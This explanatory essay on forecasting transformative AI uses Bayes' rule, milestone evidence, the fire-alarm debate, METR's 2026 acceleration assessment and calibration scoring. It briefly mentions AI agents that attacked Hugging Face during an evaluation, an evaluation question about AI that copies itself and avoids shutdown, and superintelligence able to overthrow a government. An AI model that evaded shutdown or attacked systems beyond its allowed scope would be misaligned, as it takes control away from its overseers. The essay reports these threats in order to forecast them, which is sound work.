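| Prior | Expected at the start | 3 units took three years, as expected | 3 units took 18 months, and the new speed continues |
|---|---|---|---|
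| Uniform | 6 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Exponential | 6 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Heavy-tailed | 6 | 12 | 6 |

When progress is exactly as fast as expected, all three forecasters move their dates later. When it is twice as fast, the first two move their dates earlier, and the third ends up with her original date. So news of rapid progress is a reason for earlier dates only to the extent that progress was faster than the forecaster had assumed.

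More data won't necessarily make her less uncertain. When a reader asked whether a year's data would narrow the AI Futures Project's forecast of AC, a team member replied that it should on average "but also it could easily go up". If progress looks slow, the probability spreads over more years, in which compute and research staff will probably also grow more slowly. Even without a slowdown, whether her uncertainty shrinks depends on which of the three priors she uses. After an advance of 3 units, the middle half of the uniform distribution narrows from 6 units to 4.5, while that of the exponential stays at 6.6 and that of the heavy-tailed prior widens from 5.1 to 7.6.

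### Chess, Go and Olympiad mathematics

Forecasters often hope that some particular achievement will show that AGI is near. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an introductory explainer, lists past candidates including chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving. It notes that AI has managed them all, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent.

Bayes' rule shows why that reaction can be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. She also thinks a certain achievement has a 90% chance of happening by now if AGI is near and a 60% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so seeing the achievement raises her credence only to 27%. Failure would have been more informative, because she thought success was likely either way. The ratio would have been 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or one quarter, and her credence would have fallen to 6%.

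Early AI successes are also subject to a selection effect that Yudkowsky has described. People misjudge how hard tasks are for machines, and the first impressive task that AI manages will tend to be one whose difficulty they overestimated. Suppose ten tasks all seem to need 10 units of capability, but these estimates are typically off by 3 units, independently of one another. The easiest of the ten will on average need only about 5.4 units. An observer who sees AI succeed at that task and concludes that AI has reached 10 units will overestimate its capability by nearly a factor of two.

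When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but mainly that a machine could play superb chess by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Deep Blue couldn't do anything else. AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat a leading professional at Go in 2016, relied more on learning, and Yudkowsky took it as a sign that existing techniques were more general than he had thought. He still didn't know whether it meant that AGI was ten years away. He wrote that finding out would require watching a thousand Earths go through similar events.

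In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, five to ten years sooner than forecasters had expected. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament expected the first AI gold medal in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. An error of this size is strong evidence that progress was faster than people had assumed. It is much weaker evidence about how much more AI must improve to become transformative, because Olympiad problems have checkable answers and research problems often don't.

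After each of these successes, some people said that the task didn't need general intelligence. Critics call this moving the standard. The inference was correct for Deep Blue, which won even though it plainly lacked general intelligence. It is harder to defend for the Olympiad, because the systems that reached gold were general-purpose language models, and closely related models also write software and answer legal questions.

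A person who has learned from such cases will also trust her judgement less the next time. Suppose she was 80% sure that each of three tasks needed general intelligence, and machines without general intelligence then did all three. If her confidence had been justified and the errors were independent, the chance of being wrong all three times would be 1 in 125. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that her fourth such judgement is right is about 20%. If she is again 80% sure about a fourth task, she is moving the standard rather than learning from her errors.

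Sceptics tend to miss that her mistakes also suggest AC could arrive earlier than she thought, even if AGI, defined by generality, is as far away as ever. If task after task turns out not to need general intelligence, programming for an AI company may not need it either.

Milestones are more useful when forecasters specify how AI must reach them. Requiring a system that wasn't built for the task might lower the two chances in the example from 90% to 80% and from 60% to 30%. The likelihood ratio would then be 2.7, and success would raise a probability of 20% to 40%.

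### Yudkowsky's fire alarm and Grace's reply

In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no sign before AGI itself will be clear enough to make everyone take it seriously. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In Yudkowsky's view, people in a group stay calm to avoid looking foolish, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm works because it creates *common knowledge*. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

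He gave several reasons to expect no such moment for AGI. Even the people closest to a breakthrough may not expect it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he oversaw the first one three years later. The date of a breakthrough also depends on what the best-informed people know, but most forecasters know only what is widely known. And researchers tend to judge the difficulty of AGI by the tools they have now, although better tools can soon let a student do in a week what once took the field years.

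At a conference where eminent researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He concluded that their confidence about distant decades didn't come from any model of progress, since anyone with such a model should easily be able to predict something about the next two years.

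This is a good argument against confident predictions that AGI is far away, but it gives little reason to think AGI is near. Wright and Fermi are memorable because they were wrong, and many people who said "fifty years" about other technologies were right or too optimistic. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that the state of mind behind the prediction feels the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. He also expects that after the next breakthrough nobody will know how many more breakthroughs AGI needs, which is close to an exponential prior in the terms used above.

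Grace (2021), who led the AI Impacts surveys, replied that fire alarms don't work like this even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks alarms mostly help in more ordinary ways, by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, giving a nervous person something objective to point to, and signaling that somebody in authority wants the building empty.

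Grace agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react to danger, but she thinks it doesn't paralyse them. One person mentions a smell, another goes to look, and concern builds. People took action on the ozone layer and on recombinant DNA in roughly this way, without one event that convinced everybody. She therefore rejects the choice between acting at once and waiting for a signal that will never come. She advises people to keep reading the evidence and to correct for a bias towards looking relaxed.

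Since then, opinion has changed more in the way Grace described. Each AI Impacts survey has given earlier dates than the one before. According to the explainer, some people saw the release of ChatGPT as a partial alarm, but no single event accounts for the change. Yudkowsky's narrower claim has also held up, since no achievement so far has produced agreement.

Grace and Yudkowsky also draw different lessons about what to do with future evidence. Grace points out that people design fire alarms in advance. They decide how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings, at a time when deciding this doesn't make anyone look frightened. Nobody has built an equivalent for AI, but institutions could. Yudkowsky doubts that people who put off acting now would act on a future sign.

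### What two camps expected to learn by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute has measured how much forecasters expect future evidence to change their minds about the risk from AI, though not about the date of AGI. Its report *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed strongly about that risk worked together to find out why. Half were "concerned" and half were "skeptics", most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

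Two groups, one skeptical and one concerned about AI risk, forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because of the public and political response to AI, not because of anything a skeptic had said. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between them.

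The participants and staff then proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues scored the most promising by expected change, the size of each possible update weighted by its probability. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points on average, or by about 5%.

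The group medians for this question show why the figure is so low. A "yes" would raise the skeptics' estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance, but their estimate would be 25% after a "yes" and about 23% after a "no". A skeptic at 0.1% can't expect large changes in any case. If she saw more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, her estimate today would have to be higher than 0.1%.

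Questions about achievements in AI were little better at shifting estimates of catastrophe. Both groups thought AI would probably reach a coding milestone by 2030 (65% and 70%), but the skeptics' estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% whether it did or not. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, the skeptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell slightly.

The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds, and one of the most informative for the concerned group was whether respected safety researchers would. Grace similarly says that a famous scientist's public worry about AI is more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was. It can be sensible to treat a well-informed colleague's change of mind as evidence. But if they all wait for one another, nobody changes their mind, as when people stay in a smoke-filled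 room because nobody else reacts.

These results don't carry over directly to timelines. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, so they largely agreed that very capable AI was coming. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some skeptics saw a real chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years. The medians for a broader set of very bad outcomes over that period were 30% and 40%.

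Disagreements about near dates should be easier to settle. Suppose one forecaster gives AC a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 10%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1. If it has, the evidence favours the first by 6 to 1. Disagreements are harder to settle when both forecasters expect the milestone after 2040 and differ over how to interpret the next few years of progress.

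### Writing the likelihoods down first

The two-year question that Yudkowsky put to the researchers can be the start of a better procedure. A forecaster lists observable events, and for each one writes down how likely it is if the milestone is near and how likely it is if it isn't, before she knows what happens. The following numbers are invented. They are for someone who gives AC a 20% chance within three years and looks at one event at a time over the next year:

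| Event in the next year | Chance if AC is near | Chance if it is not | Credence if it happens | Credence if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach an 80% horizon of eight hours on a company's own tasks | 60% | 15% | 50% | 11% | 14 points |
| AI agents match a human-led research team on equal time and compute | 40% | 4% | 71% | 14% | 12 points |
| Spending on AI computing power falls | 5% | 25% | 5% | 24% | 6 points |
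| A new model sets a record on a well-known mathematics benchmark | 95% | 85% | 22% | 8% | 3 points |

The last column weights each change by its probability, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for its cruxes, though it used a logarithmic scale. The benchmark record would probably get the most press coverage, but it has the lowest value. The most valuable events test whether AI can already do the job, so they are partly about where the threshold lies, while the spending question is about the speed of progress.

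Writing the numbers down first matters because people find events less surprising once they have happened. Suppose the first event occurs, and the forecaster now feels that it had a 40% chance even if AC was far off. That figure lowers her likelihood ratio from 4 to 1.5, so her credence rises to 27% instead of 50%. Without a written record, she would not notice that her estimate had changed.

A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog asked for something similar. He worried that nobody could test the group's model until AC arrived or 2031 ended, and wanted smaller milestones, with a record of what each named forecaster had predicted and when each milestone came. Such a record would mostly test forecasts of speed. To learn where the threshold lies, forecasters would also have to write down what they expect AI at each level to be *unable* to do. If agents reach a one-month horizon and a company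 still needs its engineers, someone who had put the threshold at one month would have to raise it.

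## Judging whether a revised forecast was justified

In November 2026, Eli Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone from about 2030 to 2027. If he had written down his likelihoods beforehand, anyone could check whether the evidence justified such a large revision. Few forecasters keep such a record, so outsiders usually have only the published estimates. They can apply two tests from probability theory to those estimates, one for the direction of the revisions and one for their size.

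### Revisions in a predictable direction

A forecaster's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This rule is called *conservation of expected evidence*. The forecaster who gave the Automated Coder (AC) a 20% chance of arriving within three years also saw a 24% chance that agents would reach an eight-hour horizon on a company's own tasks within a year. If they did, she would raise her credence in AC to 50%, and otherwise she would lower it to 10.5%. The weighted average is 0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 10.5%, or 20%, so her expected change is zero even though a small drop is more likely than a large rise.

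In "Predictable updating about AI risk" (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the rule to people who accept in the abstract that very capable AI is coming but will become much more worried when they see it. If they can predict that they will be more worried, they should be more worried now. The rule also applies to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. If a forecaster is 90% sure that next year's models will raise her credence in its arrival by a given date to at least 40%, her credence today should be at least 36%.

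An outsider can look for a long run of revisions in one direction, which may be a sign of error. If each revision is equally likely to go up or down, five upward revisions in a row have a 1 in 32 chance. But the odds are often uneven. A forecaster who expects many small moves down and a rare large move up will have long runs of downward revisions without making any mistake. The test applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, not to the median forecast of when it will happen, which usually drifts later while nothing happens. A median that keeps moving earlier is therefore more suspicious than one that keeps moving later.

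Cotra's 2020 model gave transformative AI roughly a 15% chance by 2036. Two years later she raised that to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. The change in probability corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3, but new evidence explains only part of it. She was also picturing a somewhat lower bar for transformative AI, and she had reconsidered arguments that were already available in 2020. Conservation of expected evidence assumes that forecasters have thought through everything they know, and none have. Repeated revisions in one direction may therefore mean that they keep finding the same kind of mistake, and if so, they should suspect there are more.

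Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians later at the end of 2025, largely because their new model assumed less help from AI before full automation than the old one had. In April 2026 they moved them earlier again. Their revisions haven't drifted in one direction, but a critic could reasonably ask whether their forecasts swing too much.

### How much movement is too much

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) worked out how much a forecaster's beliefs should swing, in "Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating". They square each change in her credence and add up the squares to get her *movement*. They measure her uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule:

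expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

This follows from conservation of expected evidence. Let p be her credence now, q her credence after the next piece of evidence, and E the average over the possible outcomes. Since E(q) = p, the expected squared change is E(q²) − p². The expected fall in uncertainty is (p − p²) − (p − E(q²)), which also equals E(q²) − p².

Suppose a forecaster publishes four estimates for the same event:

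| Credence | Squared change | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 15% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| 50% | 0.1225 | 0.25 |

Her uncertainty started at 0.09 and can't fall below zero, so her expected movement over the whole life of the question was at most 0.09. She has already moved 0.185, about twice that, and is less certain than when she began. People who give too much weight to the latest news and too little to their prior tend to produce sequences like this.

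One sequence of forecasts still proves little, because the result holds only on average. Suppose a perfectly rational forecaster starts at 10% and hears nothing until the question resolves. Nine times in ten she drops to zero, a movement of 0.01, and one time in ten she jumps to 100%, a movement of 0.81. Her average movement is 0.09, but one time in ten it is more than four times 0.185. If she first heard news that took her to either 50% or zero, her total movement would exceed 0.185 one time in five.

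An average movement of 0.185 over 200 unrelated questions, all starting at 10%, would be hard to explain by luck. But nobody has 200 unrelated questions about transformative AI. AC, SAR and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) depend on the same progress, so their probabilities mostly rise and fall together. The AI Futures Project's forecasters have also changed milestones over the years and tended to publish medians. Their swings since 2025 may have been excessive, but we can't establish that with this calculation.

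A forecaster can keep her movement low by reacting slowly. Going from 10% to 50% in four equal steps gives a movement of only 0.04. But if all the news behind those steps had arrived before the first one, she could have predicted the other three, and she would fail the test of direction.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November revisions followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than they used to, and how much of the change is due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included a review of internal data and about fifteen interviews.

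METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In passages that thezvi quotes, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

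METR's estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, which finished training between July and October. METR took their scores from Anthropic and did not try the models itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that including new unreleased models made its figure higher than the 1.7 given earlier in the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model.

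Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for this lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, which would exaggerate the recent change, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

The choice matters a great deal for the part of the speed-up that comes from AI. If AI causes 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72, times as fast. The same calculation with other inputs gives:

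| Total speed-up | AI causes half of the increase | AI causes 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.52 |

METR meant the 80% to apply to its own estimate of about two, so the other rows only show how much the answer depends on that estimate. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The all-developer figure would put AI's contribution just above that range.

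In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model gave far higher numbers, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. With the weights used earlier for labour and computing power (0.55 and 0.45), a true twelvefold gain in labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast, which is more than even the threefold speed-up that METR would not find surprising. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain in productivity is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a similar survey.

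METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

### From a faster pace to an earlier date

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. The scenario *AI 2027* reaches that speed-up five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, which was Kokotajlo's, implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of the post's forecasters now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. METR's report was the largest reason for the revised forecasts, but not the only one.

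A large jump can be coherent. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR in 2027 a 25% chance. She thinks a report like METR's has a 12% chance of appearing if SAR is coming in 2027 and a 1.33% chance if it isn't. The report then has a 4% chance overall (0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 1.33%). If it appears, the likelihood ratio is 9, her odds go from 1:3 to 3:1, and her credence rises to 75%. If it doesn't appear, her credence falls to 22.9%. Weighted by probability, the two credences average 25%, as they should. Her update to 75% is coherent even though the 50-point jump is a movement of 0.25, more than she should have expected over the whole life of the question.

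Surprise alone doesn't justify the jump, however. In every row below, the forecaster starts at 25% and the report has the same 4% chance of appearing:

| Chance of the report if SAR comes in 2027 | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.33% | 9 | 75% |
| 8% | 2.67% | 3 | 50% |
| 6% | 3.33% | 1.8 | 38% |
| 4% | 4% | 1 | 25% |

The forecaster therefore has to explain why a doubled pace today would be so much less likely if SAR were going to arrive later. A doubled pace alone would not bring Lifland's forecast forward to 2027. If his old median was mid-2030, he expected a wait of about 3.6 years from November 2026. Doubling the expected speed would cut that to 1.8 years, putting SAR in the second half of 2028. Even that overstates the effect, because his old forecast already allowed for some speed-up from AI. So he must also have changed his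 mind about how much progress will accelerate from here, or about how far away SAR is.

The group's argument covers both. They reran their model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for SAR in those futures is February 2027. In the typical one, AI was already about as good as a median researcher at choosing which ideas to pursue (*research taste*) by September. On this view, the speed-up is evidence that AI is already closer to SAR than people thought. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

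This kind of filtering is risky when the model assigned the observation such a low probability. The futures that remain come from unusual settings of the model, and the surprise might instead mean that the model is wrong. The group tried to find out why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. Filtering on 1.7 also treats METR's central estimate as exact, when the true figure could easily be 1.3.

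Some evidence also counts against the claim about taste. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that this could change. Later in November, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments could speed up research a good deal without having much taste. METR's report is therefore strong evidence for earlier dates, but a reader with no other evidence can defend a ratio of 3 more easily than 9.

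### Mowshowitz's charge of late updating

Zvi Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly after METR's report. He writes on his blog, thezvi, that many of the November revisions "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously". Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, and six weeks before METR's report, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

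Updating late doesn't change where a forecaster should end up. If the companies' statements had a likelihood ratio of 3 and METR's report contributed a further factor of 3, she should have gone from 25% to 50% in September and to 75% in November. If she ignored the companies and made the whole move in November, she would still reach 75%, but her October forecast of 25% was too low. A reader who did update in September should therefore make a smaller move in November than she did.

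But there were decent reasons to wait. Mowshowitz accepts that, on public models alone, one could validly argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed apart from a single step up with Claude Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Company claims were also weak evidence because the companies gain from impressing investors. METR had no such interest, and its staff had expected the opposite. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because of diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power. Confirmation from sceptical outsiders is new evidence even when a company has already made the same claim about itself.

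Anthropic's public statements had also been cautious. Its August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but one smaller than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was less certain of that limit, giving a central estimate just under 2 and describing a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Some of what forecasters learned in November was therefore already true in August, when they had no way of knowing it.

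The criticism is most justified for a forecaster who could have predicted in October what METR would find. Suppose she was 80% sure that METR would confirm a doubling and knew that this would bring her credence to 75%. Her credence should already have been at least 60% (0.8 × 0.75). The criticism doesn't apply to someone who expected METR to find little or no acceleration.

### The evidence readers cannot see

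Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR writes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

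Brinsa complains that the public got a verdict without the evidence, and he wants an audit that a second team could repeat. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

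A reader can estimate how much the missing evidence matters. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that METR's judgement is uninformative, meaning that METR had a 4% chance of reporting a doubling whether or not SAR was near. In the example with a ratio of 9, the probability of the report becomes 9.6% if SAR comes in 2027 and 2.13% if it doesn't. The ratio falls to 4.5 and her credence rises to 60% instead of 75%, so this much distrust reduces the update but is far from cancelling it.

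Mowshowitz infers the opposite, that METR has a stronger argument than the one it could share publicly. That is probably true, but METR had already seen the redacted evidence when it settled on "about twice", so a reader who accepts that figure and then adds more for the redactions counts the same evidence twice. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves after seeing everything, and they say much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

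METR also has possible conflicts of interest. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Both might make it gentler with Anthropic, but it contradicted the company's public account of its own speed, which suggests that these pressures didn't determine the result.

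Naam's evidence from real work at OpenAI and Google points to slower progress, and he says Anthropic has not released equally detailed, high-quality data. If it did, his method could test METR's conclusion. McCandlish promised that within weeks the company would share its own analysis of its speed and where it stands against its safety policy. Success rates on real research tasks, broken down by task length and month, would be more useful to a forecaster than another index score.

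On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on slowing AI development. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. He also said that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can confirm the original date or the delay. Anyone grading the forecasts that assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" will have to decide whether this delay counts.

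### Cotra's and Christiano's warnings

Cotra, who now works at METR, says in a comment that thezvi quotes that Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Rodriguez describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR reaches a similar but more careful conclusion about older models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

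Cotra's warning matters for what Anthropic should do now, but it adds little to a forecast of SAR. Her warning relies on her colleagues' report, so it isn't independent evidence. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2, and a rise from 1.97 to 2 has no special effect on the date of SAR.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a more dramatic warning. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises it as a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. This is a much higher bar than SAR, so anyone who agrees with him should give SAR at least the same chance by then. Christiano (2026), in the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also points to AI's automation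 of mathematics and to the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation. The attack is better evidence about whether people can control such systems than about when they will arrive.

Others soon shortened their timelines too. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence without a slowdown. He treats METR's report as substantial evidence and relies on Greenblatt's extrapolation from it. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) says he was already shortening his timelines and that Christiano's interview gives him further reason to do so.

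A reader who updates separately on each of these people's forecasts will count METR's report several times. She should ask what each of them knows that isn't in the report. Christiano's experience inside AI companies and government may give his forecast some extra weight, but that he shortened his timelines in the same month as everyone else adds very little.

Evidence against an early date deserves the same treatment. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by thezvi, also lists among the interview's topics why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. Companies might be holding back their best models or running short of computing power to serve customers. But we would also expect slower growth if benchmark scores were rising faster than the models' usefulness. In August, the AI Futures Project used revenue as one of three ways to estimate when AC would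 arrive, so a forecaster who trusted that method then should respond to the slowdown by moving her forecast somewhat back toward a later date.

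## What calibration means for an event that happens once

A forecaster can update her estimates exactly as Bayes' rule requires and still be wrong throughout. The usual check on her probabilities is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts.

### Calibration, resolution and scores

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) explains calibration with weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days she gave a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for her other percentages. Experienced weather forecasters come close to this. But someone who announces the long-term frequency of rain every morning is also calibrated. She lacks *resolution*, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones, so her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

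Two common scores reward both qualities. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its sign is reversed here so that a lower number is better on both scores. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and three forecasters predict each day's weather. The second and third pick out the same 40 days as more likely to have rain, and it rains on 24 of those and on 6 of the other 60.

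| Forecaster | Her forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% every day | Yes | 0.210 | 0.61 |
| Discerning | 60% on the 40 days, 10% on the rest | Yes | 0.150 | 0.46 |
| Overconfident | 90% on the 40 days, 10% on the rest | No | 0.186 | 0.59 |

The Brier score can be split into parts. The constant forecaster's 0.210 measures how variable the weather is. Picking out the wetter days lowers the score by 0.060, and saying 90% when the true rate is 60% raises it by 0.036. The reduction is larger than the increase, so the overconfident forecaster beats the constant one despite being badly calibrated.

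Both scores are *proper*, which means that a forecaster expects her best result when she states her real credence. But they treat small probabilities very differently. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 5% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are close, at 0.90 and 1.00, while their logarithmic scores are 3.0 and 6.9. A forecast of 0% would get an infinite logarithmic penalty.

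### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of many unrelated events, but such events happen 20% of the time. To have an 80% chance of catching the error, with a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a calibrated forecaster, a checker needs roughly 85 cases. If 10% is right, about 8.5 of the 85 events will happen, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so 14 or more would be suspicious. If the true rate is 20%, the average is 17, and the count will reach 14 about four times in five. Smaller errors need more cases to detect. Telling a true rate of 60% from a stated 50% requires about 195 cases, and telling 2% from 1% requires nearly a thousand.

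The arrival of transformative AI will provide only one outcome for checking a forecaster's calibration. Asking about it in ten different ways doesn't add outcomes, because a single arrival date settles the questions about 2028, 2029 and every later year together. Related milestones also help less than they seem to, because their outcomes may be linked. If ten milestones will either all happen or all fail to happen, and a forecaster gives each a 30% chance, the observed frequency will be 0% or 100% even if 30% was exactly the right credence.

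Testing calibration at very small probabilities takes an impractically large number of forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is identical except that she never goes below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the better one scores higher on the logarithmic score, and around a trillion on the Brier score. These figures assume that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the noise would cancel and about 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone will ever grade.

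### What one case can show

One case can still favour one forecaster over another. Suppose A gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and B gave it 5%, and a reader began by trusting them equally:

| What happens by the end of 2030 | A's probability for it | B's probability for it | Likelihood ratio | Reader's trust in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 for A | 91% |
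| It doesn't arrive | 50% | 95% | 1.9 to 1 for B | 34% |

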